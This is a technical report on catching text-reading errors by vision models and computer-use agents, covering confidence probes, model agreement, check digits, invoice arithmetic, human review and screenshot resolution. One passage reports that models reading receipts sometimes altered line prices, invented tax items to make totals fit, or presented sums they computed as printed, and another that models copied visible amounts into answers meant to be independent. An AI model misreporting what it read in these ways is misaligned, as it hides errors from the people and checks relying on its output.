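| Average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Five repeated samples | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Model trained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Probes on internal states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Yao and colleagues report a 7.6% gain over the best alternative, but the averages in their results show a gain of about 6.3%, or 4.4 percentage points, over the trained judge. The lead over the best alternative for each model is only 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The instruction to admit doubt had almost no effect on Qwen, which still answered nearly every question.

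The best single layers were usually in the middle of the model, though on OCRBench v2 most layers worked about equally well. The middle layers' advantage fits the evidence that later layers can override the reading formed in earlier ones.

Transfer is the main weakness. When the researchers trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other three, repeated sampling usually did better:

| Dataset used for training | Qwen, probes | Qwen, sampling | Gemma, probes | Gemma, sampling |
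|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 66.8% | 63.1% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 53.7% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 68.5% |
| HierText | 63.1% | 64.8% | 58.6% | 68.5% |
| EgoTextVQA | 62.3% | 64.2% | 57.7% | 74.0% |

Sampling used the first dataset only to set its threshold. The probes transferred best from OCRBench v2, the largest and most varied collection. A company that wants a probe for invoices should therefore train it on its own labelled invoices. It should also expect to retrain the probe when the reading model changes, because a new model has different vectors.

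The researchers also covered text with white boxes, added noise and asked about text that wasn't there. Probes trained on HierText made the right decision in 82.5% of these and similar cases. That is encouraging, but a probe that rejected every answer would also score well if nearly all the answers about covered text were wrong.

### Agreement between models

Different models may make different mistakes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, use this to check readings without knowing the correct text. They compare the first k characters of outputs i and j, using the normalised edit distance NL from ANLS, and turn the similarities into an entropy:

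sᵢⱼ(k) = 1 − NL(first k characters of i, first k characters of j)

pᵢⱼ(k) = sᵢⱼ(k) / Σⱼ′ sᵢⱼ′(k)

Eᵢⱼ = −Σₖ pᵢⱼ(k) log pᵢⱼ(k)

The average of Eᵢⱼ over the other models is meant to measure how far output i is from the rest, and a final step combines these averages into one score. Low entropy should mean that the outputs agree.

The printed formula doesn't work this way. If three models return the same text, each share p is 1/3 and the entropy is well above zero. If the third model instead returns something completely different, the first model's shares become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and its average entropy falls. The experiments presumably used another calculation. The average NL over all pairs of outputs is a simpler score with the intended behaviour, and is 0 when all the outputs agree.

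Suppose the invoice number on the paper is 40817 and three models read it:

| Model A | Model B | Model C | Average distance | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40817 | 40817 | 40817 | 0 | Right |
| 40817 | 40817 | 40317 | 0.13 | Right |
| 40317 | 40317 | 40817 | 0.13 | Wrong |
| 40317 | 40317 | 40317 | 0 | Wrong |

The two middle rows have the same score, so you can't tell from the score whether the majority is right. The score is also low because one digit is a small part of even a short number, so a threshold chosen for whole pages would probably not flag it. For names and numbers, any disagreement should be flagged. No test of agreement would flag the last row.

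How often that happens depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose model A has misread the number. If B and C each misread 2% of numbers independently, the chance that both are also wrong is 0.04%, and the chance that both make the same error as A is lower still. But if the blur makes this 8 look like a 3, B and C might each have a 50% chance of writing 40317, as A did. All three would then agree on the wrong number 25% of the time, and at least two would agree on it 75% of the time.

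### Shared errors

Models reading the same image work from the same blurred input, and if they were trained on similar text, their priors are also similar. If three models all consider "Smith" far more likely than "Smyth", the second and third add little independent evidence.

Different models' errors can be strongly correlated in tests on text questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more agreement on wrong answers between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. Multiple-choice questions raise agreement by offering few wrong answers,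 but a blurred digit also often has only one or two plausible alternatives.

A second reader is more useful if it works differently from the first, such as an OCR engine with little or no language prior. It might return "Smyth" or "Srnyth" where two general models both return "Smith". A second photograph helps when both readers are working from the same blurred image, but neither method helps when a scanner has already replaced a digit with a different, sharp one.

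### How well Consensus Entropy works

Zhang and colleagues had people score transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages, then tested how well two methods sorted those transcriptions into four quality bands. One method used a reference model to judge each transcription against the page image. The other used the same model to transcribe the page independently, then compared the two transcriptions.

| Reference model | Model as judge, F1 | Consensus Entropy, F1 | Relative gain |
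|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 | 20.0% |

The advertised gain of 42.1% is therefore the largest of three and came with the weakest judge. On nearly perfect pages, the judge did better with the two stronger models, for example 72.1 against 57.3 with GPT-4o. Those pages matter most to a company looking for one wrong digit in an otherwise good transcription. An F1 of about 50 is also too low to be the only basis for deciding which pages are safe.

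Comparing 1,000 pairs of transcriptions of about 1,000 characters each took 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor, so almost all the computation comes from the extra readings. The full system used disagreement to send 7.3% of inputs to a stronger model. This raised the score on OCRBench from 902 to 907 out of 1,000, a small gain over combining the models' answers alone.

Using the second model only when the first is unsure saves time, but it can't catch errors that the first makes with high confidence. *BLPR* (Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues, 2026) reads Bolivian number plates with a small recogniser and calls Gemma 3 only for plates it reads with low confidence.

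### Setting a threshold

A lower threshold for flagging catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The table extends the example of 10,000 fields with 200 errors to two other thresholds. The assumptions are that a clerk spends one minute on each flag and corrects every flagged error, and that an unflagged error takes up 60 minutes if it is in an amount or 10 minutes if it is in a date.

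| | Few flags | Medium | Many flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| False alarms among correct fields | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Fields flagged | 198 | 650 | 2,150 |
| Coverage | 98.0% | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Precision | 51% | 25% | 9% |
| Remaining error | 1.02% | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| Total minutes if the fields are amounts | 6,198 | 3,050 | 2,750 |
| Total minutes if the fields are dates | 1,198 | 1,050 | 2,250 |

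The setting with many flags has the lowest precision but is the cheapest for amounts, while the medium setting is cheapest for dates. A company should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field. As with retakes, an amount is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 60, and a date when it is above 1 in 10.

The company first has to count how often fields with similar scores are wrong in a labelled sample, because a raw score of 0.98 doesn't mean a 2% chance of error. Kumar fitted a curve that converts scores to error rates, and the calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034 while the AUROC hardly changed. The curve makes the scores easier to interpret, but it can't separate errors from correct answers with the same score.

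The land-register results show the same trade-off in practice. A page passes only if the lowest token probability in every field reaches the threshold, and staff still briefly check the pages that pass.

| Threshold | Pages passed | Passed pages with no errors | Wrong pages caught | Villages below 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 7 of 15 |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 5 of 15 |
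| 0.995 | 40.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 3 of 15 |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 of 15 |

Munim and colleagues chose 0.99 after seeing pages from some of the test villages, so they also chose a threshold using only other villages. The lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on those villages was 0.965, but it gave 98.7% on the test villages. They recommend starting with a stricter threshold in a new village and auditing the pages that pass.

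Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a chosen error rate. The software scores a labelled sample to find the threshold that keeps the true answer at the required rate. For each new field, it then returns every answer that meets the threshold. Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) applied this method to receipts with a 2% error target. The sets of returned answers contained the true answer 98.3% of the time, and 70% of them held a single answer. The guarantee is an average over documents like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover a new supplier's layout or a badly lit batch.

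The company also needs to check a random sample of passed fields, because checking only flagged fields can't reveal how many errors pass. If the remaining error rate really is 0.43%, it would have to check about 700 passed fields for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

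## Checking the text against rules, records and human readers

Checking text against rules can reveal a wrong digit even when several models agree on it with high confidence. For example, an account number may fail its check digits, or the lines of an invoice may not add up to the total. Each check covers only certain fields, though, and misses certain errors.

### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit that the issuer calculates from the rest of a number. Software repeats the calculation on the number it has read. If the result doesn't match the check digit, at least one character is wrong.

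Card numbers use the Luhn rule. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The sum must be a multiple of 10. For a shortened, made-up number, 408179:

| Digit | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Result | 8 | 0 | 16 − 9 = 7 | 1 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 9 |

The sum is 30, so the number passes. If a model reads the 8 as a 3, the sum is 29 and the number fails.

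The Luhn rule catches any single wrong digit, and any swap of neighbouring digits except 09 and 90. It misses some pairs of errors, such as two 8s read as 3s in positions that the rule doesn't double. Each misreading lowers the sum by 5, and a total change of 10 passes the check. On a 16-digit card, nearly a quarter of all pairs of positions allow this error.

An IBAN, or international bank account number, has two check digits after its country code. To check the made-up German number DE69 1234 5678 0000 5084 12, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides the result, 123456780000508412131469, by 97. The remainder must be 1, as it is here. Misreading 5084 as 5034 changes the remainder to 25.

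This rule catches any error in one digit and any swap of neighbouring digits. In a German IBAN, it also catches any two 8s read as 3s. But if a model reads 5084 as 6054, the long number rises by exactly 97 billion, so the remainder is still 1. About one in 97 random combinations of errors passes the check.

The passport rule comes from ICAO's *Specifications Common to all MRTDs*, the UN aviation agency's standard for machine-readable travel documents. The software multiplies the characters by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, and the last digit of the sum is the check digit. Letters again count from 10 to 35, and the filler "<" counts as 0. This is the document number from one of the standard's examples:

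| Character | H | A | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | < |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 17 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 119 | 30 | 6 | 49 | 6 | 2 | 28 | 6 | 0 |

The sum is 246, so the check digit is 6. G counts as 16, so reading the 6 as a G raises the sum to 256 and the number still passes. Confusing S with 8, F with P or G with Q also leaves the check digit unchanged, because the values in each pair differ by a multiple of 10.

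The check-digit rule catches any single digit misread as another digit, but it misses two 8s misread as 3s, wherever they appear. Each misreading changes the sum by 5 times an odd weight, and two such changes always add up to a multiple of 10. The rule also misses swaps of neighbouring digits that differ by 5, such as 38 read as 83. A final check digit covers several fields together, but it uses the same weights and so misses the same errors. Format rules can help, since a G in a date must be wrong.

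When a number fails its checksum, the software should ask for a new reading rather than repair the old one. In a 16-digit card number, changing any one of the digits could make the number pass. If only one digit is unreadable, the checksum can identify it. For example, only an 8 fits 40▯179. But the checksum then can't catch an error elsewhere in the number, because that error would lead the software to fill in a wrong digit that passes.

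### Arithmetic, dates and ranges

Most invoices contain sums that software can verify:

- quantity × price = line amount
- line amounts added together = net total
- net total × tax rate = tax
- net total + tax = amount due

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, applied rules like these to receipts. Their best results came from an 8-billion-parameter language model that they had trained to extract fields from OCR text. Per 100 receipts, those results were:

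| | Passed the checks | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| All fields right | 71 | 3 |
| At least one field wrong | 14 | 12 |

The checks caught fewer than half of the receipts with errors. They can't test item names, and the software skips a rule if a value is missing. The rules also allow a 0.5% difference for rounding, so they could miss an error of up to €7.40 on a €1,480.00 invoice.

A failed check doesn't prove a misreading either. Even with labels corrected by hand, 3.5% to 4.5% of the receipts failed. The causes included confusion between decimal commas and points, discounts shown only as a percentage, and totals that shops had added up wrongly.

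*TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) describes a system that checks columns of figures in old printed election results against their printed totals, without changing any digit to make them fit. If a column adds up exactly, the system accepts it. If it doesn't, but a second reader confirms every figure, the system releases the column with a note that the book's own arithmetic is wrong. Otherwise it withholds the column. Of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, it accepted 2,042, released 118 with a note and withheld 41. Of the 934 accepted sums that could be checked against official returns, 933 matched.

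A total can expose an error that two readers share. On a page from Minnesota, a typist and the machine both read a broken 42 as 12, but the printed total required 42. But matching the total means little when the readings are very poor. On three badly scanned pages, 23 columns from open-source readers happened to match their totals, and all 23 were wrong.

Date rules catch impossible dates, but misreading a 3 as an 8 in the last digit of the day always gives another valid date, such as 18 March for 13 March. Comparing the invoice date with the due date and payment terms can catch this error. Range checks find only large errors. If a supplier usually bills between €1,000 and €2,000, a range check would flag €1,480.00 misread as €11,480.00, but not as €1,430.00.

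Rules may catch a smaller share of errors in degraded documents than in clean text, because a misread digit usually leaves the format intact. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of clean text, a language model extracted data from ultrasound reports. Rules could detect most of its errors in dates and numbers, but these were mainly errors such as a wrong format.

### Matching names against a register

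Names have no check digits, so software often compares them with a list. *A Multimodal Pipeline for Clinical Data Extraction* (2025) describes a method for transfusion forms that replaces the OCR text with the listed category that needs the fewest edits to match. This always produces a match, which is reasonable if the right answer must be on the list.

Replacing a name with the closest entry on a list can introduce an error if the correct name isn't on the list. If a hospital's register contains a Smith but not yet a new patient called Smyth, the software changes a correct "Smyth" to "Smith", and the report goes into the wrong file. The software should therefore keep the original reading and have a person check anything without an exact match.

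A misread number can also exactly match the wrong record. Suppose a company has 2,000 customers with five-digit numbers. If the numbers are assigned at random, a misread number has about a 2% chance of belonging to another customer. If they run from 10001 to 12000, a number with only its last digit misread nearly always belongs to another customer.

Matching two fields to the same entry is much safer than matching one. A supplier's name and IBAN, for example, should both match that supplier's entry in the company's records. The company's own purchase order is especially useful because it doesn't come from the image, so it could reveal a wrong amount even if the scanner had replaced a digit before any model read it.

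### Why the readings must be separate

Arithmetic checks work only if the model reads each value from its own place on the page. If the model can see the total, it may alter a line to fit. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models reading real receipts, particularly Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes changed a line's price or invented a tax item to make the sum work. When a receipt showed no total, the models sometimes added up the lines and returned the result as if it were printed.

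Cheques have a similar safeguard because they state the amount in both figures and words. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) tested this safeguard in *CARLAR Influence* on 243 cheques whose two amounts differed in the dataset's labels. In 119 of them, one label was blank and counted as zero.

In one experiment, researchers covered the figures on cheques and asked models for the amount in figures, then had them read the amount in words from the full image. The two answers agreed on 73.7% of the cheques for GPT-4.1 and 49.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both answers may have been zero in some of these matches, but in many the model probably copied the amount in words, which was still visible when it gave the figures. A bank that compared the two answers would then find no conflict.

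If software will compare two values, it should request them separately, using images that don't show the other value. For an invoice, one request should contain a line and its column headings, and another should contain only the total and its label. The prompts shouldn't mention the sum, and ordinary code should compare the values. If they disagree, the software should request new readings without telling the model what result would fit.

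### Human review

When a field fails a check or a detector flags it, the reviewer needs to see the image crop beside the text and be able to open the full page. Showing the model's reasoning may make the review less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents faster when they were given source passages or model-written explanations, but the explanations led them to accept more wrong answers.

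Reviewers often miss plausible errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields.

The earlier cost calculation assumed that a clerk corrects every flagged error. There were 160 flagged errors in that example. A clerk who missed 16% to 30% of them would find between 112 and 134, and one who caught only a third would find 53. Comparing a digit with a crop is easier than reviewing a medical message, so 53 is probably too low.

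It is safer for the reviewer to type amounts and account numbers from the crop before seeing the model's answer. This is a form of double entry, in which two people type the same data independently. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in data from 20 sheets and asked 412 students to find them. Double entry was much more accurate than checking by eye or reading aloud, but slower.

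Double entry still leaves errors. Garza and colleagues pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found error rates of 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. If two typists each made independent errors in 0.29% of fields, both would get the same field wrong about once in 119,000 fields. The comparison is rough because the pooled studies covered different projects, but Barchard's experiment suggests one reason double entry does worse than this calculation predicts. When students made errors in double entry, they had matched the two entries to each other instead of to the original sheet. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve mismatches.

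One of the two readers can be a machine. In *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed in the questionnaire answers, software separately read the marked boxes, and staff settled disagreements by checking the paper forms. The two readings differed on 2.67% of answers at the first comparison.

A model is less useful for reviewing an existing answer. In a test described in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model reviewed data with planted errors and accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct.

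Staff also need to sample fields that passed every check. In a diabetes study described in *Quality control of phenotypic forms data*, staff retyped 5% of forms each quarter. If more than 0.5% of the entries on one type of form were wrong, they compared every form of that type from that quarter with the database. This full comparison was needed 27 times, while 384 comparisons found no errors. A company could apply the same rule to each supplier or type of field, though one wrong total in a sample of 75 invoices is an error rate of 1.3%, which would trigger a full comparison.

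### One invoice through all the checks

Suppose a supplier called Petersen sends invoice 40817, dated 13 March 2026 and due 30 days later, on 12 April. The invoice lists the German IBAN used above for payment.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts | 40 | €12.80 | €512.00 |
| Nuts | 25 | €7.50 | €187.50 |
| Washers | 60 | €9.07 | €544.20 |
| Net total | | | €1,243.70 |
| Tax at 19% | | | €236.30 |
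| **Amount due** | | | **€1,480.00** |

The company's register contains both a Petersen and a Peterson, with their IBANs, and its purchase order gives the same total. Each row below is a separate test with one or two planted errors:

| Model's reading | A check it passes | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due €1,430.00 | Usual range for the supplier | Net total + tax; purchase order |
| Amount due €1,430.00, with tax changed to €186.30 to fit | Net total + tax | Tax rate; purchase order |
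| Nuts €137.50 and washers €594.20 | Sum of the lines | Quantity × price |
| IBAN with 5034 for 5084 | Number of digits | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
| IBAN with 6054 for 5084 | Remainder after dividing by 97 | IBAN on file for Petersen |
| Peterson | Exact match in the register | IBAN on file for Peterson |
| 18 March 2026 | Valid date | Due date and payment terms |
| Invoice number 40317 | All of these rules | A person typing the number from the crop |

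Typing the number from the crop would not help if the scanner had changed the digit. A wrong invoice number can also lead to a double payment. If the supplier sends a second copy and the model reads its number correctly as 40817, a search for duplicate invoice numbers will not match the two copies, so the company should also compare the supplier, date and amount.

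## Computer-use agents that act on text in screenshots

When a model only transcribes an invoice, someone can check the result against the image before using it, but a computer-use agent often acts on what it reads within seconds. It may delete the wrong file because it misread a filename, or type a misread account number into a payment form. Once the number is in the form, nothing there shows that it came from an uncertain reading.

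### One misread digit, from screen to payment

Suppose an agent has to pay the supplier Petersen €1,480.00. The supplier's record shows the account number 61082745 in small type on a high-resolution screen, and the bank's account numbers have no check digit.

1. The harness, which is the software that takes screenshots for the model and carries out its clicks, shrinks the picture. The digits are now about 3 pixels high, and the 8 looks much like a 3.
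2. The model reads 61032745, opens the payment form and types that number.
3. The harness sends a new screenshot. The form has eight digits in the right field and no error message, so the model continues.
4. The agent asks the user, "Pay Petersen €1,480.00?" The name and amount are right, and the user agrees.
5. The bank sends the money to account 61032745, and the last screenshot shows "Payment sent".

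The screenshot in step 3 could reveal a typing error but not the misreading, because the form matches what the model read. The user in step 4 has no account number to compare. Unless the bank checks the payee's name against the account, no one may notice the error until Petersen sends a reminder.

An agent that confuses "backup-03" with "backup-08" may delete the wrong file and not detect the error, because the next screenshot shows one file fewer, as it would after the correct deletion.

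### Where the picture loses detail

A screenshot starts out much cleaner than a photograph, but it can lose detail at several points on its way to the model.

| Stage | Possible loss | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Small text, or long values cut off with dots | Look at the screen at full size |
| Remote desktop | Compression before the picture reaches the local screen | Compare it with the remote computer's own screen |
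| Capture | Saving as JPEG | Check the file format |
| Harness | Shrinking | Compare the size of the image sent with the size of the screen |
| Provider's service | More shrinking | Request an error message instead, where the service allows it |

A remote desktop shows the screen of another computer over a network. If the connection compresses the picture, even a lossless capture on the local computer will include the compression damage. Some remote-desktop programs send a rough picture first and sharpen it a moment later, so waiting briefly before the capture can make the text clearer.

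Anthropic's *Computer use tool* guide suggests compressing large screenshots to improve performance, but its *Vision* guide warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds. The *Vision* guide recommends inspecting the images that the model actually receives. For screens with important numbers, PNG is safer because it is lossless. PNG uploads are larger but don't use more tokens, because Claude's token count depends only on the image's width and height.

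The harness may also shrink screenshots. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, reduces screenshots of a 3,456×2,234-pixel MacBook screen to about 1,372×887, or 40% of the original width. Users can't change this in the settings, so Anthropic advises them to enlarge text in the program on screen if Claude can't read it.

With earlier versions of Anthropic's computer-use tool, the service could shrink oversized screenshots without notice. The August 2026 version rejects them with an error, so developers have to choose how to resize them. The service still silently shrinks most other oversized images by default, though developers can ask for an error instead.

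### Letter height on a 4K screen

A 4K screen has 3,840×2,160 pixels. If a program uses 14-pixel type, its lower-case letters are about 7 pixels high and its digits about 10. After shrinking,

height in the image = height on the screen × (image width / screen width)

At 1,280×720, for example, the letters are 7 × 1,280/3,840, or about 2.3 pixels high. These are the heights at the sizes that Anthropic and OpenAI allow or recommend:

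| Image sent to the model | Size in pixels | Lower-case letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's basic recommendation | 1,280×720 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Limit of 1.15 megapixels, for earlier Claude models | 1,430×804 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| A reduced size that OpenAI recommends | 1,600×900 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic's recommendation for Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,920×1,080 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Limit of about 3.75 megapixels, for Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576×1,449 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
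| OpenAI's "original" setting | 3,840×2,160 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

In Vohra and Xu's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read only half of the random codes correctly when the capitals were 4.2 pixels high. The digits in the first three rows are no taller than that. Other models and fonts will give different results, but an agent shouldn't rely on images this small for account numbers.

Larger screenshots cost more. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a 1,280×720 screenshot costs about half a cent and a 2,576×1,449 one about two cents. A long task can involve dozens of screenshots, and the harness may resend earlier ones with every request.

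Enlarging the text on screen avoids most of this trade-off. If the user sets the 4K screen to display everything at twice the size, letters in the 1,280×720 image double to 4.7 pixels, the same as in the much larger Claude image without that setting. However, less fits on the screen, so the agent has to scroll more, and some older programs ignore the setting.

### Shrink first or send the original?

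The main advice in Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) is to shrink screenshots before sending them. It recommends starting at 1,280×720 for the Claude 4.6 family and 1,920×1,080 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, written for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, instead recommends "original" detail, which accepts up to 10.24 megapixels, enough for a 4K screenshot (8.3 megapixels) without shrinking.

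The two companies were solving different problems. Anthropic wanted to prevent misplaced clicks, which occur when the service shrinks a screenshot and the harness doesn't convert the coordinates. Shrinking the screenshot before sending it keeps the coordinates consistent, but it doesn't make the text easier to read.

For reading text, it is usually best to send the largest image the model accepts and convert the coordinates properly. OpenAI also reports strong results at 1,440×900 and 1,600×900 when original images use too many tokens, but in the context of click accuracy, not transcription. For document images, OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends the "original" setting for tiny text, handwriting and poor scans.

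Every Claude model from 4.7 onwards, including Fable 5.2, accepts images up to 2,576 pixels wide. This includes all the models that support the August 2026 computer-use tool, but Anthropic's sample code for that tool still shrinks screenshots to the old limit of 1.15 megapixels. A developer who copies the code gets letters 2.6 pixels high from the 4K screen, when they could be 4.7 pixels high.

A 4K screenshot also fits GPT-6 Astra's default setting without shrinking. It has about 8,160 blocks of 32×32 pixels, below the limit of 30,000, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*.

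Old screenshots can also limit the size of new ones, because a request to Claude with more than 20 images has a stricter size limit for each image. Anthropic's computer-use guide gives this limit as 2,000 pixels per side, and the newer *Vision* guide gives it as 3,000. A 2,576-pixel screenshot is within the newer limit, but a developer following the older one would have to shrink it, leaving letters only 3.6 pixels high.

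### What the robustness tests measure

Researchers have tested agents on degraded or altered screens, but they usually count correct clicks or finished tasks, not correctly read characters.

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested grounding in graphical user interfaces (GUIs), which means finding the item on a screenshot that matches a description. At low resolution, the success rate of the UGround model fell from 86.8% to 70.2%, and that of OS-Atlas fell from 82.3% to 44.9%. Blur, noise and changes in colour or contrast lowered success rates by at most about 5 percentage points.

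The stated low resolution of 256×784 pixels is probably a limit on the total number of pixels, not the shape of the image, since it equals exactly 448×448. A 1,920×1,080 screenshot would then shrink to about 597×336, and 7-pixel letters to about 2 pixels. UGround could still find most targets at this resolution, probably because a button also has a shape, a colour and a usual position. An account number has no such clues, so a good clicking score at low resolution doesn't mean the model can read the numbers.

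*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) changed web pages in controlled ways and tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 390 clicks. Setting the browser's zoom to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Reducing only the text size made no significant difference to accuracy on average, although 4% to 17% of individual clicks switched between correct and incorrect.

The researchers reduced type to 80% of its size but never below 11 pixels, so lower-case letters were still more than 5 pixels high. The result may not hold for the 2-pixel letters of a heavily reduced 4K screen.

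Models in this test sometimes read the text correctly but clicked in the wrong place, such as on the label "First Name" instead of the box below it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents on whole tasks. They used 207 web and phone tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, delays, misleading labels and visual changes. The share of tasks completed fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% relative to clean conditions. The largest fall, from 14 completed tasks (40.0%) to 3 (8.6%), was on a set of only 35 phone tasks.

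Visual disturbances caused the smallest average relative fall, 16.0%, compared with 35.3% for delays and interruptions. But the visual group includes pop-ups that cover part of the screen, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of unreadable text. A blurred greyscale page caused almost no loss.

The test's success measure also overstates how reliable an agent would be at work such as payments. Wu and colleagues counted a task as completed if at least one of three runs succeeded. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each run would complete 94% of tasks by this measure (1 − 0.4³), but a company can't send a payment three times and keep only the correct one.

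The study also measured how often agents avoided unsafe actions. Claude's computer-use agent did so in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. An agent can therefore become more dangerous when the screen is difficult, whether or not it finishes the task. The study doesn't show how many unsafe actions began with a misreading.

### Direct evidence of misread text

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early browser agent, provides the clearest evidence that misreading affects agents. When Operator had to transfer a complicated value, such as an API key (a long password for software) or a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters from the screen and retyped them. OpenAI found that this led to recognition errors, and that random-looking strings were especially difficult. Copying and pasting the values would have avoided these errors.

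In one task, Operator had to find a genetic sequence of the Ebola virus and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the correct answer. OpenAI attributes the failures to errors in reading or counting characters. Even with 99% accuracy per letter, a model would get all 60 right only about 55% of the time.

However, the reference answer printed in the report has 61 letters. If the graders required an exact match, a perfect 60-letter answer would also have failed. The extra letter may be only a printing error, but it makes the score of zero a less reliable measure of reading.

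Misread keys and wallet addresses are also easier to catch than many misread account numbers. A service will normally reject a wrong key, and Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum that catches most misreadings. If an account number has no checksum, the misread number may belong to someone else's account.

OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of wrongly removing labels from many emails, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. Misreading a name or date could have caused some of these errors, but OpenAI doesn't give the causes, so the 13% error rate doesn't measure how often Operator misreads text.

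Operator is an old system, and newer models read small text better. But any model that retypes a long number from a screenshot, as Operator tended to do, can introduce an error that copying would avoid.

### A safer procedure

The best protection is to avoid reading critical values from pixels. Where that isn't possible, the harness can provide a clearer image and check the value before the final step.

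| Step | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Get the value as text from a file, page source or accessibility tree | Setup work for each program | Scans, remote desktops, outdated or hidden entries |
| Enlarge text in the program | More scrolling | Programs with a fixed text size |
| Save screenshots as PNG | Larger uploads | Pictures that a remote desktop has already compressed |
| Zoom in before reading | One more image and a short delay | Detail lost before the capture |
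| Copy and paste | A few more actions | Blocked clipboards and incomplete selections |
| Read the value back | Another reading or a comparison in code | Both readings come from the same unclear picture |
| Ask a person before the final step | The person's time | People who approve without looking |

### Text without reading pixels

A web page usually contains its text as characters, which a script can read directly. OpenAI's computer-use guide describes a setup in which the model writes short scripts that inspect the page and operate the browser. Such a script could copy 61082745 from the supplier's record into the payment form without the model having to write the digits.

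The script still has to select the right text. A page may contain an old account number in a hidden field, or separate numbers for payments and refunds. It may also store a value in a different form from the one on screen, such as an amount in cents.

Desktop programs often provide information about their interface through the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and other items that operating systems maintain for screen readers and other aids. The tree can give a text field's exact contents as characters. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL completed 7.0% of 358 desktop tasks from screenshots alone, 15.6% from the accessibility tree, and 20.7% with a shorter, better organised tree.

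These gains can't be attributed to better reading alone, because the tree also gives each item's position. The model also did poorly on spreadsheets, where exact numbers matter a lot. It completed none of the 46 tasks with screenshots or the ordinary tree, and two with the improved tree.

The tree can also mislead a model by listing items that aren't visible, repeating the same item under several names, or mixing a pop-up with the window behind it. Long trees also use many tokens. Takeshita and colleagues cut the tree to about 22% of its original tokens, with an average of roughly 3,500 or fewer in every program, but shortening long passages could remove a value that the agent needs.

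Combining sources of information is therefore more practical than relying on one. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a system that uses accessibility data first, then OCR and finally the image itself. It checks the screen again after each action that changes something. With this system, the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 41.1% to 50.0% on a set of Mac tasks.

The gain was about 10 points where programs provided good accessibility data and about 6 where they didn't. The smaller gain, from 27.8% to 33.3%, would match a rise from 10 to 12 successes in 36 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

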